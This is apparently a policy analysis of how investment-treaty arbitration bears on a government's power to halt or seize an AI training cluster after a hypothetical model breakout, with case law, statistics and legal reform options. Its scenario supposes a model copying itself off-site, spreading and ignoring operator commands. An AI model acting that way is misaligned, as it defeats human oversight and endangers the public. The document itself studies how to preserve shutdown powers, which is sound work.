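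Some states have since become worse at paying awards. Quinn Emanuel reports that Spain's unpaid awards rose from eight to fifteen in one year, and a Wolters Kluwer publication is titled *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State*. *Compliance with ISDS Awards* (Chernykh, Langford and colleagues, 2022) also questions the common assumption that states generally pay.

If a state refuses to pay an ICSID award, a national court may check only that the award is authentic. The New York Convention lets a court refuse to enforce other awards on limited grounds, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or a conflict with public policy. Under either system, embassies and warships are immune from seizure. In 2021 a court in the British Virgin Islands held that Pakistan was immune from Tethyan's attempt to enforce its ICSID award there, though the overwhelming majority of courts have enforced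 such awards.

The Yukos awards were not ICSID awards, so Russia could challenge them in the Dutch courts. It did so until October 2025, when the Dutch Supreme Court rejected its final appeal. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion with interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025). In March 2026 an English court dismissed Russia's objections to enforcement, except over about $50 million in costs (BCLP's *Latest Development in the USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* (2026)). Russia is not known to have paid. Britain would probably pay, because it has far more commercial property abroad to protect.

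### Can a state afford it?

Britain's public sector spends roughly £1.4 trillion a year, or about $5 billion a day. The table adds four years of interest at 5 per cent to each claim, with no deductions.

| Order at Larkfield | Claim | With interest | Equivalent in British public spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day halt | $1.2 billion | $1.5 billion | 7 hours |
| One-year halt | $14.7 billion | $17.9 billion | 3.6 days |
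| Permanent closure | $17 billion | $20.7 billion | 4 days |
| Seizure of everything | $37 billion | $45 billion | 9 days |

Britain could pay for a month's halt without much difficulty, but the other three sums would be very painful. The €1.425 billion that Germany paid Vattenfall is close to the cost of the shortest halt. Poorer states would struggle with much smaller sums. Quinn Emanuel notes that an award of $355 million reportedly caused budget problems for the Czech Republic. The $5.9 billion award against Pakistan came in the same month as a $6 billion loan to the country from the International Monetary Fund.

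The harm that an order prevents could be larger than any of these sums. In 2017 a self-spreading program called NotPetya, which could not plan or adapt, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide, by a White House estimate. A 30-day halt that cost $1.2 billion would be worthwhile if it had more than a 12 per cent chance of preventing similar damage. Compensation doesn't change this calculation, because it moves the cost of the lost computing from the owner to taxpayers without adding to it. A one-year halt would cost more than NotPetya did, so it would be worthwhile only if it might prevent something considerably worse, such as a long failure of the electricity grid.

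## Could arbitration stop or delay a shutdown?

Arbitration could stop or delay a shutdown if a tribunal told the government to suspend it while the case continued, or if ministers held back because they feared what the case might cost. A tribunal is very unlikely to get Larkfield restarted during the emergency. Fear of the cost is the more serious problem, though it would probably do the most harm years earlier, while officials were drafting the shutdown powers.

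### Orders before the award

Provisional measures are interim orders or recommendations that a tribunal makes before it decides the case. Article 47 of the ICSID Convention lets a tribunal "recommend" measures to preserve either side's rights if it thinks the circumstances require them, but tribunals treat these measures as binding. ICSID's *Provisional Measures* explains that tribunals typically ask whether a measure is necessary, urgent and required to avoid irreparable harm. Mondaq's *ICSID Member States Approve Amended 2022 Arbitration Rules* says they must now also consider the effect on each party.

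Most tribunals define irreparable harm as harm that a later award of money could not compensate for. That is a difficult test for Larkfield's owner to meet, because most of its losses in a halt would be rent. It would have a better argument if the halt were about to bankrupt the company.

*Provisional measures in investor-state arbitration* (Goldberg, Kryvoi and Philippov, 2023) examined 160 decisions made between 1972 and 2022. Tribunals granted 28.5 per cent of investors' requests in full and another 21 per cent in part. In cases against Britain, Switzerland and the countries of the European Economic Area, they granted only 14.5 per cent in full. These rates are at best a rough guide to how a tribunal would treat a request to stop a shutdown, because many of the requests concerned matters like criminal investigations or the preservation of evidence.

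Some treaties, including the American treaty with Rwanda and the CPTPP, forbid a tribunal to "enjoin the application of a measure" that the investor says breaches the treaty. This rules out the order Larkfield's owner would most want, a suspension of the halt. A Singapore company that owned a British Larkfield would therefore have to use the 1975 treaty rather than the CPTPP to seek that order.

### Ecuador and the seized oil

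In 2006 Ecuador passed a law that gave the state at least half of the extra income oil companies earned when prices rose above the level at the time of their contracts. The next year Ecuador raised the state's share to 99 per cent. Perenco, an oil company said to be under French control, began an ICSID case in April 2008 and stopped paying.

On 19 February 2009 Ecuador started collecting about $327 million, and Perenco asked the tribunal to intervene. Five days later the tribunal asked both sides to leave things as they were. Ecuador replied that it could not guarantee this, and on 3 March an enforcement court ordered the seizure of Perenco's oil.

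The tribunal's full ruling, ICSID's *Decision on Provisional Measures* (2009), came on 8 May and barred Ecuador from collecting the money or ending Perenco's contracts while the case continued. The tribunal thought the seizures could cripple or even destroy the company's business in Ecuador, and that damages would not adequately compensate for that. Ecuador had argued that the order would infringe its sovereignty. The tribunal replied that interim measures against a state always restrict its freedom to act, and that a state accepts a duty to comply with them when it joins ICSID. To protect Ecuador in case it won, the tribunal wanted future disputed payments to go into an escrow account.

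Ecuador did not comply. About a week later, its state oil company tried to auction 1.4 million barrels of the seized oil, but nobody bid, according to Investment Treaty News' *Ecuador defies provisional measures in dispute with French oil company*. In June, another tribunal made a similar order in favor of Perenco's partner, Burlington. Ecuador took over the oil fields that July. A decade later, Perenco's tribunal ordered Ecuador to pay the company about $449 million.

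*Perenco* shows that a tribunal may try to stop a state from enforcing its own law, and that a determined government can ignore the tribunal and pay later. But that dispute was about money, so an escrow account could protect both sides. If Larkfield restarted on a tribunal's order and the model then attacked a hospital, money set aside by the owner would not undo the harm.

An earlier request against Ecuador failed in 2007, when the *Occidental* tribunal refused to order the state to restore an oil contract it had already ended. The tribunal reasoned that once a state has used its sovereign powers to end a contract or licence, forcing the state to perform it is "legally impossible". The *Perenco* tribunal declined to say whether that reasoning was right. If it is, a government that revoked Larkfield's permits outright would be safer from an interim order than one that only suspended them,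 even though revocation would probably cost the owner more.

### Could anyone rule within thirty days?

Goldberg and colleagues found that an ICSID tribunal takes about 124 days on average to decide a request for provisional measures. Rules adopted in 2022 require a decision within 30 days of the tribunal's formation or the last submission, whichever is later. But a new claimant has no tribunal yet, and the two sides often need months to appoint one. Until then, ICSID's secretary-general can only set a timetable for written arguments. A 30-day halt would almost certainly end before anyone had the authority to rule on it.

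A tribunal that is already sitting can move much faster. In *Pezold v. Zimbabwe*, a sitting tribunal took one day to rule after the government raided the investor's premises. If Larkfield's owner was already in arbitration over one halt when the government ordered another, the owner could ask that tribunal for a temporary order the same night.

Some arbitration rules also provide for an emergency arbitrator, one person who can make an urgent interim decision before a tribunal exists. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce (SCC) has to appoint one within 24 hours of an application, and the arbitrator then has five days to decide. The SCC's *Emergency arbitrator decisions rendered 2023-2025 and reflections on 15 years* (2026) describes a commercial dispute over trademarks in Russia in which the SCC appointed the arbitrator the same day.

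Few data-centre owners could use emergency arbitration. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Jurisdiction of Emergency Arbitrator in Investment Treaty Arbitration* (2019) lists only three major sets of rules that offer it for investment disputes, from Stockholm, Singapore and China, and all the cases reported by then had used Stockholm's. Most treaties let investors bring claims under ICSID or United Nations (UNCITRAL) rules, neither of which provides for an emergency arbitrator. ICSID's secretariat rejected adding one when it revised its rules, because such a tight schedule could be unfair to states.

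### Emergency rulings against Moldova and Ukraine

Goldberg and colleagues knew of twelve emergency decisions in cases against states under the Stockholm rules. The arbitrators granted four requests in full and four in part, and refused four.

Several emergency applications concerned Moldova's banks. In 2014 an emergency arbitrator told Moldova to hold off enforcing measures that would have removed TSIKInvest and others as bank shareholders, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Emergency Relief in Investment Arbitration*. Another Russian company, Evrobalt, applied for similar relief on 24 May 2016, after Moldova's central bank suspended the rights of certain shareholders in a large bank and gave them three months to sell their shares. Evrobalt lost six days later. At about the same time, a different arbitrator partly granted an application by a third company, Kompozit. The arbitrators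 in the Evrobalt and Kompozit cases agreed that the treaty's six-month negotiation period did not prevent an emergency application, as CIS Arbitration Forum's *Opposite Results in Two SCC Emergency Arbitrations* points out.

An investor who wins an emergency ruling can still lose the case. In *Komaksavia v. Moldova*, an emergency arbitrator supported a request to pause the cancellation of an airport concession, because cancellation would apparently have wiped out the investment. Moldpres' *Chisinau airport's concession* reports that Moldova later won the arbitration and that a Swedish appeal court rejected the company's challenge.

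In January 2015, the gas company JKX sought an emergency arbitration ruling against Ukraine, which took no part in the proceedings. Petrov (2016), in *JKX vs. Ukraine*, explains that the dispute arose from a tax law enacted ten days before JKX filed. The arbitrator told Ukraine to stop charging royalties above a certain rate. JKX then had to ask Ukraine's courts to enforce the ruling, and in 2018 the Supreme Court refused on grounds of public policy. It refused again in a second case in 2021, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Guidance from Ukraine*.

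Ecuador defied its tribunal, and Ukraine successfully resisted enforcement. Moldova's record is harder to judge because most of the twelve decisions are not public. An interim order still has some force, because a tribunal can hold disobedience against the state later, and a government that cares about its reputation for keeping treaties may comply voluntarily. But nobody could use an arbitrator's recommendation to force a British minister to switch Larkfield back on.

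### Would a tribunal restart a dangerous cluster?

Tribunals increasingly ask whether a request for an interim measure is proportionate, meaning that the measure would do more good than harm. Goldberg and colleagues found this test in 38 per cent of all the decisions and in more than half of the recent ones. No tribunal is known to have weighed an investor's losses against a claimed threat to many lives. The closest example comes from COVID-19, when a tribunal found the urgency of an investor's request disproportionate because pandemic policies had severely constrained the state.

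At Larkfield the comparison would favour the government. Every day of the halt would cost the owner about $40 million in lost rent, which a later award could repay with interest. If the tribunal ordered the chips restarted and turned out to be wrong, no award could repair the damage. The arbitrators would also know very little about the model in the first week, so they should be reluctant to overrule the people examining it.

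That argument would weaken over time, especially if the government stopped investigating. Until then, the owner would do better to ask for something narrower than a restart. A tribunal could tell the government to preserve the logs, keep the grid connection open, or give notice before it sold any chips. After a seizure, an order not to share the model's weights would be especially reasonable, because money might not make up for a lost secret and keeping the weights secret would not make the public less safe.

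### How often do states back down?

Regulatory chill occurs when a government weakens, delays or drops a measure because it fears a claim. *Regulatory Chill in a Warming World* (Tienhaara, 2017) describes three ways this can happen. Officials may weaken a policy while drafting it, to avoid disputes in general. They may retreat after a particular investor threatens to sue. Or they may wait because an investor has sued another country over the same policy.

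In *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2021) examined 809 treaty claims filed between 1987 and 2017, and could identify a specific regulation that the investor disputed in 370 of them. By 2018, the state had changed the regulation in the investor's favour in 24 per cent of those 370 claims, which is the figure that critics of arbitration can most easily quote.

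| Outcome of the arbitration | Cases | Regulation abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 37 | 33% |
| Settled | 45 | 17 | 38% |
| State won | 99 | 20 | 20% |
| Still pending | 113 | 13 | 12% |
| **Total** | **370** | **87** | **24%** |

States dropped 20 of the measures even after winning, which is striking because tribunals do not force states to repeal anything. But the 24 per cent figure is a poor measure of regulatory chill. It counts regulations as abandoned if they expired, which was the most common reason, or if a domestic court struck them down. It also counts cases rather than laws, so Argentina's 2002 emergency law, which expired in 2018, appears 25 times. If all 25 are among the 87, leaving them out lowers the share to 18 per cent.

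Some of the changes were also sensible. Indonesia had let different agencies issue overlapping mining permits, and it adopted rules for resolving the overlaps after an Indian company sued. The data also have gaps. Moehlecke and colleagues confirmed that 180 regulations had stayed in place but could not determine what happened to 134. With the 87, these figures add up to 401, not 370, so the categories must overlap or contain an error.

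The study reports a correlation and does not claim to show a cause. It also doesn't compare the disputed regulations with similar ones that nobody disputed, some of which governments would have changed anyway. On the other hand, it leaves out every measure that a government dropped before anyone filed a claim, which may be where most chill happens.

*Investor-state dispute settlement mechanisms* (Iberrakene, Lopez Forero and Renard, 2026), a Banque de France bulletin, cites two statistical studies which found that claims against tobacco rules in one country slowed similar rules in others, with longer delays in emerging and developing economies. The bulletin does not test the effect itself, but it gives reasons why poorer states might be more afraid of claims. They have faced about 80 per cent of all claims. Excluding one very large award against Russia, the average award against them is $285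 million, compared with $113 million for advanced economies.

New Zealand is the clearest example. It delayed plain packaging for cigarettes while Philip Morris's case against Australia was pending, and passed its law in 2016, after Australia had won.

Tienhaara predicted that fossil fuel companies would copy the tobacco companies' tactic, because a claim that delays regulation in many countries can be worth bringing even if it fails. There are signs that governments making climate policy fear such claims. In *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms*, Mehranvar (2026) reports that Denmark's climate minister said a faster end to fossil fuels would mean "incredibly expensive" compensation. She also reports that France softened a 2017 law on oil and gas after a company threatened to sue. Mehranvar wants states to abolish investor-state arbitration. Neither example proves that fear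 of a claim was decisive, but the Danish remark is unusually open for a serving minister.

### The Marlin mine

The Marlin gold mine in Guatemala is more like Larkfield, because an outside body asked the government to suspend a working site to protect people. Goldcorp, a Canadian company, ran the mine in the western highlands. In May 2010 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend it while the commission considered a complaint from eighteen Maya communities, who feared for their water and health.

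In June the government said it would comply and opened an administrative process, but the mine kept running. In July 2011 the government ended the process, saying it had found no grounds for a suspension. In December the commission withdrew its request to stop the mine.

Guatemalan officials warned internally that closing the mine could lead its owner, Goldcorp, to invoke a free trade agreement or go to international arbitration and demand damages. Claire Provost and Matt Kennard reported the warning in the *Guardian* in 2015, based on documents released under Guatemala's freedom of information law. Goldcorp, a Canadian company, might have needed an American affiliate to invoke the trade agreement between Central America and the United States, which does not protect Canadian companies as such.

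These documents are strong evidence that officials considered the possibility of a treaty claim, which researchers can rarely prove, but weaker evidence that this risk kept the mine open. Guatemala also stood to lose taxes, royalties and jobs, and the two sides disagreed about whether the mine had polluted the water. Mehranvar lists Guatemala among countries that weakened environmental rules after explicit threats from investors, but the warning in these documents came from the government's own officials, not from the company.

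### The case for doubting it

Chill is hard to observe, because nobody can see the law that a government would have passed without the treaty. Officials also have little reason to admit that they gave up a good policy for fear of being sued. Companies usually threaten several things at once, including job losses and moving abroad, so even a government that clearly backed down may have had reasons other than the threat of arbitration.

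Many officials may not know enough about investment treaties to fear them. Christine Côté interviewed Canadian federal regulators in health, safety and the environment, and found that few knew much about investor claims. The most senior officials knew more, as did those in agencies that had already been through a dispute. Tienhaara contrasts this with interviews by Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott with officials in Canada's provinces, who described government lawyers checking proposals for treaty risk. The two findings are compatible, because lawyers may remove the strongest clause from a regulator's draft even if the regulator knows nothing about treaties.

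States also regulate despite threats of arbitration. Australia and Uruguay kept their tobacco laws and won their cases. When the chemical company Dow challenged Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide, other Canadian governments were considering similar bans, and the claim does not seem to have deterred them.

A state with an honest public policy still has reason to fear a tribunal, though defenders of the system argue otherwise. The outcome of a case is hard to predict, and even a state that wins may have a large legal bill. Uruguay acknowledged that it could not have defended its tobacco rules without money from a foundation set up by Michael Bloomberg. But fear of a claim can also improve a measure, if legal checks make officials record their evidence and drop a clause that favours local companies.

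### On the night, or years before?

Fear of arbitration would probably do little to delay a shutdown order on the night of a breakout. Ministers would be listening to technical advisers, and the treaty lawyers might not be in the room. Waiting a day for legal advice would reduce a possible claim by only about $40 million, and the model might be spreading in the meantime.

Germany's response to Fukushima supports this. Vattenfall had already brought one treaty claim against Germany, over restrictions on a coal plant in Hamburg, yet the government still included Vattenfall's Brunsbüttel plant in its hurried reactor moratorium. Governments also closed businesses rapidly during the pandemic, despite thousands of investment treaties.

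Fear of a claim could still affect which order ministers chose. They might prefer a 30-day halt to a seizure because it would cost far less. That would usually be a good result, but a bad one if the operator had lost control and only a seizure could contain the model. The fear would also have more influence after some weeks, when ministers would have time to read the legal advice, the possible claim would be larger and the danger would feel less urgent. They might then lift the halt too early.

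The greatest risk comes while officials are writing the law, when they have months to consult lawyers and companies and no emergency forcing them to act. They could limit the shutdown power to the very largest clusters, require proof of harm before a halt, or leave out models that are still in training. They could justify each of these choices on other grounds, so people outside the government might never learn that treaty claims had influenced it. Research that Iberrakene and colleagues cite suggests that this problem may be worse in states whose ministries coordinate well, which would include Britain, because the people drafting the rules are more likely to hear about the legal risk.

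Britain's rejection of a kill switch, however, can't be counted as an example. Its stated objection was about effectiveness. Ministers may also have worried about treaty claims, but legal advice to them is normally confidential, so the stated objection doesn't show whether they did.

An AI company would also find it harder than Philip Morris did to deter other countries from passing similar laws by suing early. Australia's packaging law applied to every cigarette packet, so Philip Morris could claim a loss almost at once. A shutdown power that no minister has used costs an owner very little, so a tribunal would have almost nothing to compensate. Duties that cost money from the first day, such as installing shutdown equipment or running emergency exercises, are easier to challenge. The first actual shutdown would be even easier to challenge, and other governments might well wait years for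 the result before passing their own laws.

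## How could a government keep the power to halt and limit what it owes?

The fastest way for a government to protect itself is to pass a clear shutdown law and agree terms with operators before they build. Changing its treaties would protect it more reliably but takes years, and some treaties let existing investors bring claims for 20 years after a state withdraws.

### A law that sets out the steps

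A statute is no defence to a treaty claim, but a good one can require officials to do what tribunals look for. Hesse lost in court because it never gave RWE a proper hearing, and Canada lost *Windstream* because Ontario left the company waiting. A shutdown law could set deadlines for the hearing and the final decision.

It could also give the authorities a series of increasingly severe orders, for example:

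| Order | Who could make it | When it would lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the site from outside networks | Regulator | After 14 days |
| Stop one named training run | Regulator | After 14 days |
| Stop the whole site | Minister | After 7 days, unless a court extends it by up to 30 days at a time |
| Take control of the site | Minister, with a judge's approval within 48 hours | After 7 days, unless a court extends it by up to 7 days at a time |

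Officials could skip a step if they recorded why the milder order would fail. The owner would receive written reasons within a day, a hearing before an independent technical panel within a week, and conditions for restarting within two weeks. The panel should have the power to lift the order, because a panel that could only give advice would offer the owner little protection.

The law should name the events that trigger the power to halt, such as a model copying itself to computers outside the site, breaking into another organisation's systems or no longer responding to the operator's commands. These triggers should cover models still in training, which Britain's rejected NC12 amendment did not clearly do. No list will anticipate everything, so the law could also allow a 72-hour order for any other grave danger.

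A statute can also set how compensation is calculated. When Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the law required an independent valuer to assume that the bank had no state support. The valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing, and the shareholders lost in the English courts and at the European Court of Human Rights. A statute could similarly require a valuer at Larkfield to assume that the model had escaped and that a competent operator would have stopped operations to look for it.

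An investment tribunal would not have to accept that valuation. But any money already paid should reduce the award, and some owners would prefer a fairly quick payment to five years of arbitration. The main risk of a detailed law is that officials may not follow it. If a minister missed a deadline in the statute, the owner would have very good evidence of unfair treatment.

### Warnings in the licence

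British nuclear site licences contain a standard condition that lets the regulator order the operator to shut down any plant or process on the site. An investor who buys a British nuclear plant would therefore struggle to argue that such an order was unexpected. A government could put a similar condition in the permit for every large training cluster and list the statutory triggers with it.

The condition would weaken any argument about legitimate expectations, and investors could allow for the risk in the price they paid. The condition would not excuse an order that was arbitrary or that singled out foreign owners. It would work better for new sites than for old ones. If the government added it to Larkfield's permit after the chips were running, the owner could complain that the terms had changed, though it would have trouble proving much loss until somebody used the power.

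### Germany buys a waiver

A government can also ask companies to give up their treaty claims. The German government (2020) planned to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG, a lignite company with Czech owners, €1.75 billion for closing their lignite power plants in stages by 2038. The parties signed the contract in February 2021. The text in the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2021) shows what the companies gave in return:

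- They accepted the compensation as settling all their claims over the planned closures, whether under German, EU or international law.
- They gave up arbitration under the Energy Charter Treaty and any other investment treaty, and promised that companies they controlled would not bring claims either.
- If a company broke that promise, the plant operator in its group would lose its compensation, and Germany could demand back what it had already paid.

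The companies can still ask German courts to enforce the contract. Germany can close some of the later plants up to three years early without paying more, if it decides at least five years ahead.

The repayment clause would deter a claim even if a tribunal ignored the waiver. ClientEarth's *The German lignite phase-out contract and investment arbitration* (2020) explains that tribunals have accepted explicit waivers of treaty claims, but that a tribunal might still hear a case despite one. With the clause, LEAG would have to expect an award of well over €1.75 billion before a claim made sense.

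ClientEarth, an environmental law group, was commenting on an earlier draft that did not cover shareholders. This was a serious gap because shareholders can often bring their own treaty claims. Germany later made LEAG's shareholders parties to the contract, and the main owners above them signed separate waivers. After LEAG's ownership changed, the government drafted an amendment that would take effect only once the new owners had also signed, including any individuals behind them whom it named. The text is in the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025). RWE's institutional shareholders, most of them foreign, did not sign the contract or a waiver.

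The waiver probably cost a lot. PowerShift's *Energy Charter Treaty* reports that the government admitted the waiver was an important factor in the size of the compensation. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Billions paid out to coal companies show how investment rules are obstructing* cites an estimate by the think tank Ember that less than 10 per cent of the total was justified. Both organisations are critics of the deal. Any such estimate also depends on how profitable lignite would have been, which became much harder to predict when electricity prices soared in 2022.

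The European Commission also doubted whether LEAG's payment complied with EU state aid rules. The 2025 amendment therefore guarantees only part of the money, including five yearly payments of €91.5 million. The rest, up to the same €1.75 billion limit, depends on a formula that uses market prices to estimate the profit each closed plant would have made. A similar formula would suit AI chips, whose rents are just as hard to forecast.

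A contract protects the state only from those who sign it. The Swiss utility AET complains in its pleading (Azienda Elettrica Ticinese, 2024) that Germany compensated lignite plants but will close a much newer hard-coal plant, which AET partly owns, in 2031 without compensation. The plant's 28 other owners are municipal utilities with no treaty claim, so AET is suing alone. Germany replied in May (Federal Republic of Germany, 2026) that AET had never carried out due diligence on German law.

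A government could get an AI waiver far more easily before construction, when the developer still wants something from the state. Larkfield's owner needed a grid connection, and might have given up claims over a properly reviewed halt to get one a year sooner. The government should ask every company in the ownership chain, including any holding company in Singapore, to sign the waiver, along with anyone who buys the site later. The waiver should still allow some claims, such as those over an outright seizure, because few lenders would finance a cluster whose owner had given up every claim.

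### Agreeing what a treaty means

Two governments can issue a joint interpretation to narrow a treaty without renegotiating it. Under the CPTPP and the American treaty with Rwanda, a formal joint interpretation binds tribunals. Older treaties usually lack a clause making such interpretations binding, but the general law of treaties still requires a tribunal to take the two states' agreement into account.

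Britain and Singapore could issue a joint interpretation saying, for example, that a temporary halt under a published AI safety law is not an expropriation, and that a state may hold the hearing after an emergency order instead of before. They could do this in months if both wanted to. They should do it before a dispute begins, because an interpretation issued during a case looks like an attempt to change the result. After the NAFTA governments issued an interpretation in 2001, one tribunal already hearing a claim remarked that it looked more like an amendment.

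Governments that agree on what a treaty exception means should put that reading in a formal document. In *Eco Oro*, Canada and Colombia both argued that the treaty's environmental exception removed the duty to pay, but the tribunal disagreed.

### Carving out AI shutdowns

Article 29.5 of the CPTPP lets each member deny investors the right to arbitrate over its tobacco control measures. A government can do this even after an investor has filed a claim, and the tribunal must then dismiss the claim. The treaty's obligations still apply, so the investor's home state could bring its own case.

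An equivalent clause for AI would be harder to write because "AI measures" is a less clear category than cigarettes and could include data rules, chip tariffs and subsidies for a national champion. The clause should cover only orders that stop or restrict computing to contain a dangerous system, and only if they are made under a published law with prompt review. It should exclude seizures, or at least those where the state keeps or uses the assets.

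Tax clauses in investment treaties offer a more cautious version. Under the American treaty with Rwanda, an investor who wants to argue that a tax is an expropriation must first put the question to both countries' tax authorities. If they agree within 180 days that the tax is not an expropriation, the expropriation claim cannot go ahead. Two countries' AI safety institutes could review shutdowns in the same way. They would understand the evidence better than most arbitrators, and the institute in the investor's home state would have little reason to excuse an obvious pretext.

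No investment treaty signed in 2025 or 2026 is known to address AI shutdowns. A carve-out for them would protect a state only from claims under the treaty that contained it. If Britain obtained one in the CPTPP but did not amend its 1975 treaty with Singapore, Larkfield's holding company would bring its claim under the older treaty.

McLaughlin takes a different approach and tries to improve how tribunals decide AI cases. He points out that most investment treaties have no exceptions at all, and that those with a "necessary" test can force arbitrators to compare technical options they are not qualified to judge. He proposes three reforms:

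- **A clearer focus on protectionism.** Treaties would define their promises more precisely, and a permanent court with an appeal stage might replace tribunals appointed for one case.
- **Principles for AI.** Treaties would draw on international standards, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles, to help tribunals recognise legitimate regulation.
- **Better evidence.** Tribunals would ask opposing experts for joint reports and accept submissions from outside organisations.

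The third reform is the easiest, since most arbitration rules already allow it. The World Health Organization made a submission in Philip Morris's case against Uruguay, and the tribunal gave its views significant weight. The second reform has become more useful since McLaughlin wrote, because in 2024 the OECD added to its AI principles that people should be able to override or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm. McLaughlin admits, however, that such principles are too general to settle a dispute. All three reforms would help an honest government win its case, but none would stop an investor from bringing a claim.

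### Leaving the treaty

A state that leaves an investment treaty usually remains exposed to claims because a "sunset clause" continues to protect investments made before it left, commonly for another 10 to 20 years.

The Energy Charter Treaty has the 20-year version. The Dutch Treaty Database's *The Energy Charter Treaty* records that Slovenia, Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands and Denmark all left between October 2024 and September 2025. Ireland gave notice in April 2026 and must wait a year to leave, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026). Britain's exit took effect on 27 April 2025. Ashurst, a law firm, explains that the treaty does not protect investments made after that date but could protect older ones for another 20 years, by which time Larkfield would have worn out four sets of chips.

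Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty at the start of 2016, but the treaty's sunset clause still allowed Rockhopper to file its claim over the Adriatic oil field the following year.

States can cancel a sunset clause between themselves if they agree to. Mehranvar recommends ending treaties by mutual consent for this reason, and cites the 2020 agreement in which most EU members cancelled their treaties with one another, including the sunset clauses. In 2024 the EU and its members agreed on a text declaring that the Energy Charter Treaty's arbitration clause had never applied within the EU, according to European Office of Cyprus' *EU notifies exit from Energy Charter Treaty*. Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on the interpretation and application of the Energy Charter Treaty* (2026) shows that they signed an agreement on the subject in February 2026 and that it has applied to Germany since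 June. The agreement does not affect investors from outside the EU, such as AET.

The wording of a sunset clause can also decide a case. After NAFTA ended in 2020, investors had three more years to bring claims over existing investments. The Canadian company TC Energy used that period to claim $15 billion from the United States for cancelling a permit for the Keystone XL pipeline in 2021. In 2024 the tribunal dismissed the case because the cancellation came after NAFTA had ended. Most older sunset clauses expressly extend the treaty's promises as well as the right to bring claims, so they would normally cover a shutdown after the treaty ends.

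A government worried about AI should therefore act before companies build the clusters. If Britain had ended its treaty with Singapore before anyone built Larkfield, the sunset clause would not have protected the site. If Britain gives notice today, Larkfield keeps its protection and only future sites lose it.

### If states agree to halt AI together

If Britain, Singapore and many other states signed a treaty requiring them to stop the largest training runs, it would not automatically override their investment treaties. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later treaty prevails over an earlier one on the same subject between states that have joined both. A tribunal could easily hold that AI safety and investment protection are different subjects, and that a state can obey both treaties by halting a cluster and paying its owner.

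The new treaty should therefore state that it prevails over investment agreements and whether owners can claim compensation. Even then, it could not take rights away from a country that had not joined. NAFTA gave priority to several environmental agreements, including the Basel Convention on hazardous waste. Canada relied on that convention in *S.D. Myers*, but the United States had never ratified it, so the priority rule did not apply. If Switzerland stayed out of an AI treaty, a Swiss owner could still bring a claim against a state that had joined, under that state's investment treaty with Switzerland.

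An AI treaty could help a government defend a halt even if it didn't override investment treaties. In Philip Morris v. Uruguay, the tribunal treated the international convention on tobacco control as good evidence that Uruguay's health warnings were reasonable. Similarly, an investor would find it hard to argue that a halt was arbitrary if dozens of states had promised to carry it out.

The existing Council of Europe convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, offers much less support. Its members agree to consider whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI, but the convention largely excludes research and development, which would include most training.

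A UN Security Council resolution would be much stronger. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations, including its duty to carry out binding Council decisions, prevail over its obligations under other treaties. In 1992 the International Court of Justice applied this rule provisionally when Libya relied on an aviation treaty against Council sanctions. A resolution would give states an excellent defence if it required them to halt certain clusters, but not if it only encouraged them to.

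Even a binding order to halt might not settle whether the state owes compensation, since a state could obey the order and still pay the owner. The UN Security Council can address this directly. When it imposed sanctions on Iraq, it also told states to ensure that nobody in Iraq could bring claims over contracts the sanctions had disrupted. A similar provision could bar claims by the owners of halted clusters, whatever country the owners came from.

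The Council could pass such a resolution within days, faster than any other tool here except an order under an existing law. But any of its five permanent members can veto it, including the United States and China, which have the most to lose from a halt.

### Why keep arbitration at all?

Arbitration gives a foreign owner some protection against a government that uses safety as an excuse for seizing a facility. A cluster's chips and models are valuable enough to tempt a government to do this. In a country with weak courts, arbitrators may be the only independent judges available to the owner, and the prospect of a $37 billion award might deter ministers from seizing Larkfield to benefit a domestic competitor. Investors who fear such a seizure may also demand higher returns or build elsewhere.

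Host countries want data centres, and many governments sign investment treaties to attract foreign money, but the evidence that this works is weak. Mehranvar quotes a 2021 review by Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki that combined 74 studies and found an effect "so small as to be considered as negligible or zero". Brazil has never ratified a traditional investment treaty, yet it received $65.9 billion of foreign investment in 2023, the fifth-highest in the world. India, South Africa and Ecuador ended many of their treaties without the collapse in investment that some had predicted.

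Brazil and India have huge markets that investors would want to enter with or without a treaty, and an average across all industries could hide an effect on projects that nobody can move once they are built. Microsoft and Google's data centre commitments in the UAE and India are more direct evidence, because neither company had the protection of an American investment treaty there. The lack of a treaty did not stop them, though they may have arranged protection in another way.

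Mehranvar would have owners rely on local courts, insurance and, as a last resort, claims by their home governments instead of arbitration. Insurance could not easily replace a treaty for a project as large as Larkfield. The World Bank's insurer, MIGA, had $31.5 billion of guarantees outstanding across 124 countries in 2024, which is less than Larkfield's cost. MIGA also covers only developing countries, and after paying an investor it can take over the investor's claim against the host state.

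A better compromise would be to keep arbitration for seizures and restrict it for temporary halts. A government can usually contain a model by stopping the chips, but it would have to take possession of a cluster to steal it. Owners would still be protected against the worst abuse, and ministers could order a short halt without fearing a claim. Halts would need a strict time limit, or a dishonest government could ruin an owner with a series of them and then buy the site cheaply.

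### Should the operator be paid if its own system caused the danger?

The argument for paying no compensation is strong. If taxpayers covered the losses from every halt, operators would have less reason to spend on isolation and testing, and investors would put too much money into risky sites.

But paying no compensation could encourage operators to hide accidents. Britain faces a similar problem with bird flu. It pays farmers for the healthy birds it culls but not for those already infected, so a farmer who reports an outbreak early receives more. An AI law could likewise compensate an operator for part of its loss if it reported a breakout immediately.

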